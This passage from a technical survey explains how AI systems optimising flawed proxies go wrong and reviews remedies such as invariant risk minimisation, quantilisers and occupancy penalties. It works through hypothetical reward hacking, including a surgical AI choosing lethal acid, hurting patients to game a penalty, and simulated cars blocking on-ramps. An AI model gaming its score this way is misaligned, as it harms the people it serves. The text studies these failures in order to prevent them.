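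De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simple tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the Atari game Pong. They gave some imitators the expert's previous action as an extra input, shown in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. These imitators either needed many more recordings to do well or never caught up with the others. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better than the others but played worse.

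Analysing the recordings more carefully didn't help. A standard method counts a feature as a cause of the expert's action if it adds information about that action once the past is known. In one task, where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the car's position and speed are determined exactly by its previous state and the previous action. Position and speed therefore add almost no information, and the method wrongly rules out both as causes of the expert's action.

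The researchers used interventions to fix this. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes, or about a billion for the 30 features they extracted from Pong. They trained a single network to imitate the expert with any subset of the features hidden, then had it play with different subsets hidden and recorded the total reward each time. They used a regression on these totals to estimate how much each feature helped or hurt, and favoured the helpful ones in later attempts.

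On the hill-climbing car and the hopping robot, this method found the correct causes and brought performance close to that of imitators trained without the misleading feature. It needed tens of attempts, whereas a rival method took about 1,500 on the hopping robot. The researchers also asked the expert what to do in situations where the subsets led to different actions. This took few questions and worked on the same two tasks, but not on the Atari games.

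The method works best when each input describes one thing. Performance fell when the researchers mixed the car's position, speed and previous action together. They tested the repair only on simple artificial tasks.

The need for a trustworthy reward is a bigger obstacle for a system that is still learning its goal. De Haan and colleagues' network could learn which features mattered because the game scored its performance. Armstrong's surgical AI has only a count of cancer cells, and if it tested its options against that count, it would choose the acid.

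Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use neither the reward nor questions to the expert. They intervene only by changing the state in which the system starts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that influences the expert, though it may leave some byproducts visible. The result still concerns what the expert responds to, which is relevant to learning a goal only if the expert pursues that goal well.

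### Rewarding people for a byproduct

Rewarding a feature is also an intervention, because people change their behaviour to get the reward. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a company that scores applicants for programming jobs partly on their contributions to open-source software. Applicants will contribute more to raise their scores. This will make them better programmers if contributing improves their skill, but not if good programmers just happen to contribute more.

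Miller and colleagues measure the difference as

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \text{ after people respond to the rule } f\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,Y\,],$$

where $Y$ is the quality that the company cares about. They call the response *improvement* if this is positive and *gaming* if it isn't. It can be hard to guess which will happen. Rewarding employees for punctuality sounds like a way to raise productivity, but Miller and colleagues cite evidence that it doesn't.

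There is a proof that anyone who can reliably design rules for improvement must also be able to work out causes. Suppose a hospital had a method that, for any data and any costs of changing behaviour, either found a rule that led to improvement or reported that none existed. The hospital knows that patients' thanks and cures are directly linked, but not which causes which. It could ask the method for a rule that improves cures when people can change only thanks. If the method finds one, thanks cause cures; otherwise, cures cause thanks. The hospital could find the direction of every causal link by repeating this for each linked pair of variables. Records alone don't generally contain that information, so the method would have to get it from somewhere else.

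The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise its effect on average. Miller and colleagues also stress that they haven't shown that good incentives are impossible. A designer can still run experiments or use what people already know about causes.

Rewarding a byproduct can even improve the outcome we want. In one of their examples, $X$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $Z$, and the rule rewards only $Z$. If it is easier to raise $X$ and $Z$ together than to raise $Z$ alone, people will raise both, and $Y$ will improve. A hospital that pays its surgeons for thanks may get more cures if curing patients is the easiest way to be thanked. If an AI had an easier way to produce thanks, that condition would no longer hold.

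### Looking for relations that hold everywhere

Doctors can't run an experiment that assigns cancer patients to bad operations. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) suggests using the differences that already exist between data sources, called *environments*. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another, the link between cows and grass is strong but unstable. Engineers usually shuffle such collections together, which loses this information.

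The thanks example shows why the link between success and its effects is often unstable. Suppose another hospital cures 80 of every 100 patients, and its cured and uncured patients say thanks at the same rates as in the first hospital. Then 72 of the cured patients and 6 of the 20 others say thanks, so the chance of a cure given thanks is 72 in 78, or 92%, compared with 75% in the first hospital. A system that learned the figure in one hospital would be wrong in the other.

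Arjovsky and colleagues work through a case in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The variance of $X_1$, and of the noise in $Y$, is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in $X_2$ always has a variance of 1. Predicting $Y$ by least squares gives these weights:

| Features used | Variance 10 | Variance 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cause $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Only the effect $X_2$ | 0.95 | 0.98 |
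| Both | 0.09 on $X_1$, 0.91 on $X_2$ | 0.05 on $X_1$, 0.95 on $X_2$ |

When a predictor uses both features, nearly all the weight goes to the effect, $X_2$, because it is less noisy. Only the predictor that uses the cause alone has the same weight in both environments. It is also the only one of the three whose error wouldn't become huge if someone later set $X_2$ to a million.

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) tries to find such stable predictors automatically. Let $R^e(\Phi)$ be the error of a predictor $\Phi$ in environment $e$. The practical version of the method makes

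$$\sum_e \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 \Big)$$

as small as possible. The gradient measures how quickly the error in one environment would change if someone scaled all the predictions up or down there. It is zero in every environment only if no environment calls for a different scaling, and $\lambda$ controls how much this counts compared with accuracy.

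To test the method, Arjovsky and colleagues trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits, which limited accuracy from shape alone to 75%. They also coloured the digits so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test. An ordinary network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. A network trained with IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, close to the 73.0% test score of a network that saw only grey digits.

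### When a byproduct looks stable

A year later, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proved that this success depends on having enough environments. In the paper's linear model, IRM is certain to find the right predictor only if there are more environments than unstable features. Otherwise, the predictor that scores best on IRM's objective relies on unstable features, because a combination of them can look stable.

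Suppose a cure raises thanks by 3 points and tax payments by 1 point in one hospital, and thanks by 1 point and tax payments by 3 points in another. Each feature is unstable, but their sum rises by 4 points in both hospitals, so IRM does not penalize the sum if the amount of noise is also the same. A third hospital where a cure raises each feature by 1 point would show that the sum is unstable too, because it would rise by only 2 points there. The coloured digits had only one unstable feature and two environments, which may be why IRM did well there. Medical records can contain hundreds of features that vary between hospitals.

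For non-linear systems such as neural networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that even with more environments, some predictor matches the ideal one on almost all the training data but relies on byproducts in situations far enough from that data. If the correlations reverse there, it can be wrong almost every time. The proof shows that this predictor would score well under IRM, but it doesn't show that training would produce it. If the training environments were varied enough to rule out such a predictor, ordinary training should work about as well as IRM.

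*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also reports that several predictors may be stable in every environment, and that the one that does best in training can still do badly in a new one.

Researchers have proposed many variants of IRM. *Risk extrapolation*, for example, penalises a model when the size of its error differs between environments. The 2026 review *Context-Adaptive Inference* presents it as a way around some of IRM's problems, but Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that their negative results also apply to it.

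*Against All Likelihood* (2026) still supports the idea, arguing that learning should aim at what holds across environments, since a probability describes only one of them. But suitable environments are hard to get. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a spurious feature can also look stable if the environments don't vary the right things. For example, if two hospitals cure the same share of patients and the patients are equally polite, thanks will predict a cure equally well in both. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests IRM on text and avoids this problem by varying the strength of the shortcuts between training sets. That works for a test, but it requires already knowing what the shortcuts are.

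Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that the number of environments matters less than how much they differ. They measure how far the average value of a byproduct shifts between environments when the stable features stay the same. If it doesn't shift at all, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are stable. In one type of problem, halving the shift quadruples the data the learner needs. Two very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than twenty similar ones, as long as the differences affect all the byproducts.

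Zhou and colleagues also construct problems in which the data determine the answer, but finding it may take far too long. An exhaustive search would succeed with a moderate amount of data. Any fast method that succeeded would also solve another problem, which the paper assumes no fast method can solve. This result concerns the worst case and depends on that assumption, so it doesn't show that ordinary datasets are this hard. For practical work, they suggest measuring how much the environments differ before blaming the algorithm.

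### Which effects are worth having

An AI could have complete causal knowledge and still not know its goal. Suppose the surgical AI knew that cutting removes the growth, that removing the growth lengthens life, and that a longer life leads to more tax payments and a higher risk of dementia. Survival, taxes and dementia are all effects of a successful operation, and this causal chain doesn't show that survival was the goal and cutting only a means.

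Causal methods come closer to the goal if success means a person's verdict on the whole outcome. Survival is then a cause of the verdict. In the diagram that Tien and colleagues draw for preference learning, valued features influence the reward, and the reward influences which outcome the person prefers. Byproducts correlate with valued features only because the two share a cause or because of how researchers collected the data. The AI could describe two patients who differ only in the tax they paid and ask the person which patient's operation went better. Developers can build the same experiment into training data by editing one feature of an example.

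But such an experiment finds whatever influences the verdict. If people prefer longer answers because they are longer, length is a cause of their preference, and a method that looks for causes will keep it. Someone still has to decide whether length should count. Miller and colleagues similarly argue that calling a response to incentives "gaming" rather than "improvement" often expresses a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system.

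Causal knowledge helps people see what options they have. For example, an AI that knows dementia is an effect of old age and doesn't help people live longer can work out that preventing dementia wouldn't shorten anyone's life.

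## Can an AI keep every correlate and still improve on the examples?

An AI that can't tell valued features from byproducts could try to keep all of them as they are in the successful examples and improve only the score. Armstrong proposes this for the surgical AI. The AI would note how common each listed feature is among past patients who did well, then look for the treatment that removes the most cancer cells while leaving its own patients with roughly the same pattern of features.

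Armstrong gives no formula, but a simple version would subtract a penalty from the score:

$$S - \lambda D.$$

Here $S$ is the percentage of cancer cells removed, $D$ is the average gap in percentage points between the AI's patients and the successful past patients, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the figures look like this:

| | Best past operations (scalpel) | Laser | Acid |
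|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer cells removed | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Survive the operation | 98% | 99% | 0% |
| Alive five years later | 80% | 88% | 0% |
| Thank the surgeon | 90% | 84% | 0% |
| Paying tax five years later | 70% | 73% | 0% |
| Complain about pain | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Develop dementia | 22% | 24% | 0% |
| Average gap $D$ | 0 | 10 | 70 |

The scalpel gets 90 points, the laser $99 - 10\lambda$ and the acid $100 - 70\lambda$. The AI chooses the acid if $\lambda$ is below about 0.017 and the laser if $\lambda$ is between that and 0.9. If $\lambda$ is above 0.9, the penalty is too strong, and the AI goes back to copying the surgeons by choosing the scalpel.

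The AI can also reduce the penalty by making its patients worse off. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it would gain 3.3 points if 40 more patients in every 100 complained about pain, and the simplest way to achieve that may be to hurt them. It would lose 1.7 points if it gave patients a drug that prevented all dementia. Armstrong accepts that his AI would cause some excessive pain, make sure that the risk of dementia didn't fall, and prod patients to thank it and fill out their tax returns. In this version, the AI would also lose points for the extra patients who are alive after five years, because $D$ counts a change in either direction. Counting only the harmful changes would fix this, but the AI would have to identify which ones are harmful.

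The penalty also applies only to what the AI measures. A treatment that left patients unable to taste food would incur no penalty if nobody had recorded their sense of taste.

### Matching the averages

An older method shows why it can make sense to preserve features without knowing which ones matter. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng wanted a computer to learn driving from an expert. Drivers weigh speed against following distance, pedestrians and much else, and Abbeel and Ng didn't think they could write down the right weights. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(s)$ of known features $\phi$. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

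Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the list of feature totals that a way of behaving $\pi$ produces on average, with later moments counting for less, and let $\mu_E$ be the expert's list. The average total reward is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If the two lists are within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other,

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

The left-hand inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the other holds because $w$ has length at most 1. The result is true for every allowed $w$, whether it gives dementia a positive weight, a negative weight or none, so the system can match the expert's performance without finding out what the expert wanted.

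The same inequality bounds the difference in both directions, so a system that matches the expert's averages to within $\epsilon$ also can't beat the expert by more than $\epsilon$.

To find a match, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeatedly looks for weights under which the expert beats every behaviour found so far by more than $\epsilon$, and trains a new behaviour for those weights. It stops when no such weights exist. They also prove how many examples are enough. For six features, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 6,600 operations if each operation counts as a single step. If a weighted sum of the features only approximates the true reward, the loss grows in proportion to the largest error in the approximation.

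*Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) points out that the guarantee holds only if the method scales the features the same way the true reward does. If the AI records survival as a fraction of a century, for example, an error of 0.05 looks small but amounts to five years of life.

Many different behaviours can also produce the same averages, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes. If every patient of one surgeon lives for ten years, while half of another's die at once and the rest live for twenty, the average survival time is the same for both surgeons. Armstrong's AI would detect the difference if it compared the whole distribution of survival times, which is a stricter requirement than matching the average.

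### Choosing among ordinary actions

Another way to limit an AI is to restrict it to actions people already take. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantiliser*. It ranks ordinary actions by their expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 0.01$, the surgical AI would pick at random from the best 1% of the surgeons' operations. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the motive with the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not that causes a crash.

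If surgeons choose an action with probability $p(a)$, a quantiliser chooses it with probability at most $p(a)/q$. Its expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times the surgeons', whatever the harm is. If one ordinary operation in 10,000 is disastrous in a way that the score doesn't reflect, at most one in 100 will be for a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$.

Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, sets out when this is the best strategy. Suppose ordinary behaviour has a hidden cost of at most $k$ on average. The quantiliser can then guarantee a result of at least

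$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score in the top } q] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

For example, suppose the scores of ordinary actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $k = 0.02$. Copying ordinary behaviour guarantees $0.5 - 0.02 = 0.48$. Picking from the top fifth guarantees $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, which is the best possible here. Picking from the top 1% guarantees only about −1. If $k$ were 0.5 or more, no quantiliser could guarantee more than copying does.

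Carey's analysis assumes that hidden effects are only ever bad. If hidden gains and losses can both be unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. For example, the operations that remove the most cancer cells may be those where the surgeon took less care to spare nerves, so a quantiliser could lose the unrecorded benefit of sparing them. If losses are limited and only gains are unlimited, the AI may do better by choosing the action with the highest score. Carey thinks it is an open question whether any important real tasks suit quantilisers.

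The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. If the AI picks from the top half of actions ten times in a row, it can make a sequence $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely as it was among surgeons. This matters if the harm comes from a combination of steps that are harmless on their own.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a readily buildable design. But language models often use something close to it, where the system writes $n$ answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. This makes any given answer at most $n$ times as likely as before, so $1/n$ plays the role of $q$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that reward hacking is inevitable when developers select answers this way with an imperfect score, and offers a method for tuning how strongly to select for the score.

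Feature matching, quantilisers and Armstrong's proposal limit different things, and only Armstrong's gives the AI a reason to use a laser that no surgeon has used.

| Method | What stays close to the examples | What people have to set | What it does about the laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | Average features | Allowed error $\epsilon$ | Allows it if the averages match, but gives no reason to prefer it |
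| Quantiliser | Actions | Fraction $q$ | Never chooses it |
| Armstrong's proposal | Distribution of outcome features | Strength of the penalty | Prefers it if the penalty is moderate |

Armstrong objects that people have no obvious way to choose $q$. They would have to guess how far an AI could push the score in harmful ways, and how low to set its target to prevent that. He thinks a distribution of features is easier to calibrate, especially with human feedback. He is partly right, since the records show what the distribution should look like, and the differences between good surgeons suggest how much variation is normal. But the records don't show how many extra cancer cells would justify a given change in the pattern.

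### A guarantee for correlated scores

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves a result about how far a system can depart from ordinary behaviour before its score can no longer be relied on. It starts with a *base policy*, an existing way of behaving, such as what surgeons do now. A score $\tilde R$, or *proxy*, is *r-correlated* with the true reward $R$ if the two have a correlation of $r > 0$ over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount elsewhere. The paper calls it reward hacking when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy gets.

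Let $G$ be how much more true reward a new policy $\pi$ gets on average than the base policy, and let $g$ be its average gain in the proxy. Each gain is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The theorem states that

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The system can measure $g$ but not $G$. The square root is a penalty for departing from the base policy. It depends on the *occupancy measures* $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$, which record how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the new policy and the base policy. The quantity

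$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}} - 1\right]$$

measures how much more common the policy's choices are than they were under the base policy. The penalty shrinks as $r$ approaches 1, because a more reliable proxy needs less caution.

Suppose surgeons operate carefully half the time and hastily half the time. The proxy is one standard deviation above average for careful operations and one below for hasty ones, and $r = 0.8$. If the AI always operates carefully, its choices are twice as common as before, so $\chi^2 = 2 - 1 = 1$. The theorem guarantees a true improvement of at least

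$$\frac{1}{0.8}\left(1 - \sqrt{0.36 \times 1}\right) = 0.5$$

standard deviations. With $r = 0.3$ it would guarantee only 0.15.

Now suppose the AI always performs an operation that surgeons choose 1 time in 100, and whose proxy score is three standard deviations above average. Then $\chi^2 = 99$, and with $r = 0.8$ the bound is about −3.7. The operation may still be excellent, but the theorem no longer rules out serious harm.

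The theorem doesn't apply to anything the base policy never does, so if surgeons have used neither the laser nor the acid, it covers neither. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a version for true rewards that depend only on which situations occur, not on the actions taken. If the situations describe the patient's condition and leave out the instrument, this version covers a laser that leads to familiar conditions but still doesn't cover acid. This is close to a mathematical form of Armstrong's proposal.

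Even a policy that stays within familiar behaviour may get no useful guarantee. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, there are cases where some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but the bound never rises above zero. In other cases, the policy with the highest bound also has the highest true reward.

### Experiments with the penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the theorem into a training method called *Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization* (ORPO), which maximises the proxy minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. They tested it on five tasks with flawed proxies. In a traffic simulation, the goal was for self-driving cars to shorten everyone's commute, but the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely.

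The researchers compared the method with the penalty developers normally use for chatbots, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two policies' actions. The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of how much more common an action has become, whereas $\chi^2$ grows with the ratio itself. An action that becomes 100 times as common contributes about 4.6 to the KL penalty and 99 to $\chi^2$. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

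| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
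| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Policies that optimised the proxy with no penalty always did much worse than the base policy, and those trained with the $\chi^2$ penalty always did better than it. In the insulin task, where the proxy favoured saving money on insulin, a penalty on actions alone didn't help. A system can give slightly less insulin at each step, which hardly changes its actions, until the patient's blood sugar is far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the possible penalties on actions alone can guarantee an improvement.

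The $\chi^2$ penalty achieved about 84% of the gain from training on the true reward in the traffic task and 86% in the insulin task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The base policy in the pandemic task was probably so far from the best one that staying close to it left little room to improve. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer normally couldn't measure.

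### Preparing for the worst

A follow-up study drops the assumption that the proxy is the right thing to maximise. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, and train the system to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In the same notation as before, the true gain $G$ is then at least

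$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

For the AI that always operates carefully, $g$ and $\chi^2$ are both 1, so the guarantee rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The bound is better because the gain in the proxy already accounts for part of the departure from the base policy, and the penalty applies only to the rest.

In tests by Liu and colleagues, the new method did better than ORPO in the worst case and remained competitive on the true reward. They also found that ORPO sometimes led the system into situations that the base policy never reached, where no guarantee applies. The network that estimated how unusual each situation was hadn't trained for long enough, and training it more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits.

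Planning for every correlated reward can make a system too cautious, since many of those rewards are implausible. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a version that considers only weighted sums of known features. It did best when the list of features was right, but worse when the true reward depended on features missing from the list. People also have to choose $r$, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to do so yet. They used values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

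*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, is cautious for a different reason. Laidlaw and colleagues list it among the methods that try to infer the true reward from the proxy and its context. It treats a written reward function as evidence about what its writer wanted in the situations they had in mind. The person who decided to count cancer cells was thinking of operations with scalpels, where a low count is a good sign. Many possible goals would explain that choice, and they assign different values to outcomes outside such operations. If the AI plans for the worst case across these goals, it will avoid the acid, but it may also avoid the laser, because laser burns could be a disaster under some of them.

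The same reasoning explains why it can be sensible for an AI that doesn't know whether dementia is good or bad to keep it at its usual rate. Changing the rate in either direction could make things worse, so leaving it unchanged is the safest choice in the worst case. But people know that dementia is bad, so this caution would deprive patients of a benefit that the AI could provide after asking a person one question.

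### Relaxing the constraint

The obvious objection to all these methods is that they preserve the flaws of the examples and prevent large improvements. A similar dispute followed the post *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, which proposes that people describe a goal in many overlapping ways and hide some of the descriptions from the planner to use as tests. If a plan fails the hidden tests, the system shuts down. A commenter objected that a clever unexpected solution and a harmful exploit differ only in whether people like the result, so a system that blocks one will block the other. The post's author replied that an exploit takes advantage of a difference between the stated goal and the real one, and that tests which include only things people actually want needn't block good solutions.

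They largely came to agree that the drawback comes from requiring things people merely expect. In surgery, requiring patients to survive rules out the acid but no good treatment, whereas requiring them to complain about pain at the usual rate rules out painless surgery. Armstrong's AI starts by requiring both because it can't yet distinguish what people want from what they merely expect.

Armstrong replies that the AI can relax its caution gradually, unlike the permanent caution he sees in inverse reward design. It would make small changes at first, ask people what they think of the results and of possible further changes, and go further where they approve, including by dropping features they say it may ignore. It would also avoid pushing even a valued feature to an extreme. For example, freedom from pain normally goes with other signs of a good life, so the AI should stop reducing pain before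 those other signs disappear, as they would if it drugged its patients into constant cheerfulness.

The AI would also have to treat people's approval with some caution. Armstrong expects people to underestimate how uncertain they are about what they want. An AI that is good at finding unusual options may also describe them seductively without meaning to, because seductive descriptions win approval. He therefore wants the AI to treat its conversations with people as a noisy and biased source of information, and to stay more cautious than they ask it to be.

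There is some evidence that such feedback can be efficient. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has people compare the behaviour of a system trained on a flawed reward with that of a reference policy, then corrects the reward only where it was too high. On benchmark tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, this worked much better than learning a reward from comparisons alone. A few targeted corrections may be enough, so a hospital might need to ask only about how the AI's patients differ from the surgeons'.

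Gradual relaxation still depends on noticing when a change has gone too far. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know in advance at what point further optimisation will start to do harm, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a fixed limit on optimisation. They mainly worry that people might permanently lose control of such systems and be unable to go back a step. A hospital can usually go back to its old methods, but it may take a long time to find out that it should. It would know within a day whether a new technique reduced pain, but an effect on dementia might not show up for twenty years, after the AI had operated on thousands of people.

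## How can a byproduct be removed from what the system sees or represents?

The surgical AI can stop protecting a feature once people tell it that the feature doesn't matter. Armstrong wants people to say which features the AI may ignore and which it may reduce. A hospital would let it ignore tax payments and thanks, and would want it to reduce dementia. He also wants people to describe imaginary operations that are better than any in the records, such as one that removes the cancer without pain, costs little and lets the patient go home quickly. If no surgeon has managed all of this at once, the records can't show that people want it.

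The AI can ignore taxes by no longer looking at them. It can't do the same with dementia, because it has to see dementia in order to prevent it. Removing a byproduct from what the system sees therefore works only if the byproduct is harmless.

Armstrong expects two difficulties with asking people. The first is that many of the features an AI finds, like the green brightness that guided some of the maze agents, will have no neat human name. Armstrong thinks an AI could gradually learn which features people use in their thinking, and so which questions to ask. The second difficulty is that people misjudge their own preferences. A hospital might say that the AI can ignore how often patients phone after an operation, then find out later that the calls were the earliest sign of complications.

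### Two meanings of "decorrelate"

Suppose the hospital is right that tax doesn't matter, and asks an engineer to "decorrelate" the AI's score from tax payments. This could mean *invariance*, where changing a patient's tax doesn't change the score as long as everything people value stays fixed, or *zero correlation*, where scores don't tend to rise or fall with tax across all patients. A score that measured exactly how well patients fared would be invariant but would still correlate with tax, because patients who live longer pay more of it.

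Zero correlation is the wrong thing to ask for here. Let $V$ be how well a patient fared and $S$ the tax they paid, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let their correlation be 0.9. The best linear prediction of $V$ from $S$ is $0.9\,S$. Removing everything that tax predicts leaves $V - 0.9\,S$, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(V - 0.9\,S) = 1 - 2(0.9)(0.9) + 0.9^2 = 0.19.$$

Only 19% of the variance in how well patients fared is left. No other weighting of $V$ and $S$ does better, because every weighted sum of the two that is uncorrelated with $S$ is a multiple of this one. This sum's correlation with $V$ is $\sqrt{0.19}$, or about 0.44. If the correlation between $V$ and $S$ were 0.5, 75% of the variance would remain, but only 2% would remain if it were 0.99.

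The new score isn't invariant either, since it takes points off for paying tax. Suppose Ann's outcome and tax were both one standard deviation above average, while Bob's outcome was average and his tax was half a standard deviation below average. Ann gets $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ and Bob gets $0 + 0.45 = 0.45$, so the AI would rate Bob's operation as better.

A good score does pass a correlation test restricted to patients who fared equally well. $V$ is the same for all of them while tax still varies, so a score equal to $V$ has no correlation with tax in this group, whereas $V - 0.9\,S$ falls steadily as tax rises.

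### Which condition fits which data

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out when each kind of correlation test is appropriate. They call a predictor $f$ invariant to a byproduct $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$, where $X(z)$ is the text or other data that would have existed if $Z$ had been $z$. Nobody can check this directly in ordinary records, because each review or patient appears in only one version. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive statistical conditions that every invariant predictor must satisfy. The right condition depends on what causes what.

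| How the data arise | Example, where the byproduct is a review's cheerful or gloomy tone | An invariant prediction is unrelated to tone |
|---|---|---|
| The label influences the text | Guessing a product's category from a review of it | among products of the same category |
| The text influences the label, and a shared cause links the label to the byproduct | Guessing how many readers found a review helpful, when book buyers both write more cheerfully and vote more generously | across all reviews |
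| The text influences the label, and the choice of records links the label to the byproduct | The same task, when the records include mostly reviews that are cheerful and helpful or gloomy and unhelpful | among reviews that readers found equally helpful |

The last row also assumes that tone tells us nothing more about helpfulness once we know the rest of the text.

Zero correlation across all the data is the correct requirement for the middle row only because Veitch and colleagues assume that the part of the text unaffected by tone is also statistically unrelated to tone. They acknowledge that this assumption may be false in practice, and that their method would then discard more information than necessary. The assumption is false in the surgery data, where long life leads to higher tax payments.

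The researchers tested the theory by training a language model on Amazon reviews with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. When the model had to guess a product's category, the penalty for correlation across all reviews made its predictions change more when the researchers swapped positive adjectives for negative ones, while the penalty for correlation within categories made them change less. In an artificial version, the researchers altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a meaningless signal. With the right penalty, changing the signal altered only 1.4% of the predicted labels. With the wrong penalty, it altered at least 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty badly reduced accuracy.

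A score can satisfy the right condition without being invariant. For example, it might respond to tone in opposite directions for two kinds of product, and the effects could cancel out in the averages.

### Deleting an input

If a byproduct has its own column in the records, an engineer can delete the column. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues tested this on CartPole, a standard task in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. To the four inputs that described the cart and the pole, they added eight shortcut inputs that indicated the best action during training, then replaced the shortcuts with noise in the test. One agent received all twelve inputs and the other only the original four.

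| Task | Inputs | Score with shortcuts working | Score with shortcuts replaced by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pole | All 12 | 416 | 15 |
| | Original 4 | 500 | 500 |
| Long pole | All 12 | 460 | 23 |
| | Original 4 | 487 | 487 |
| Heavy pole | All 12 | 490 | 14 |
| | Original 4 | 346 | 347 |

The noise did not affect the agent with four inputs because that agent never received it. But deletion can hurt performance. With the heavy pole, the agent without shortcuts did clearly worse for as long as the shortcuts worked.

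The researchers knew which inputs to delete because they had added them. In a hospital, someone would have to sort hundreds of columns, and other columns could stand in for a deleted one. In the noisy regression from earlier, the learner put a weight of 0.76 on the byproduct. Suppose that byproduct is tax payments, and the hospital deletes it but keeps pension contributions, which have a correlation of 0.8 with $V$. The equations for the best weights become

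$$2\,w_C + 0.8\,w_P = 1, \qquad 0.8\,w_C + w_P = 0.8,$$

and their solution is $w_C \approx 0.26$ and $w_P \approx 0.59$. The AI now relies on pensions instead, and would be wrong about any patient whose pension changed for unrelated reasons.

Deletion also fails when a valued feature and a byproduct come from the same inputs, as distance and signed distance did in the robot feeding task. Similarly, a language model works out the length of an answer from the same words it needs to judge the content, so there is no separate length input to delete.

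### Erasing a direction

A neural network turns each text or image into a list of numbers, called its *representation*. If a property such as length corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, an engineer can try to erase that direction and leave the rest. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) introduced an exact method for this. It proves that a linear classifier, which adds up the numbers using fixed weights, can do no better than a constant guess at detecting a concept if and only if the average representation is the same with and without the concept.

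The method makes these averages equal in three steps. It rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the direction that correlates with the concept, and then undoes the rescaling. Of all the linear edits that hide the concept from linear classifiers, this one changes the representations least on average.

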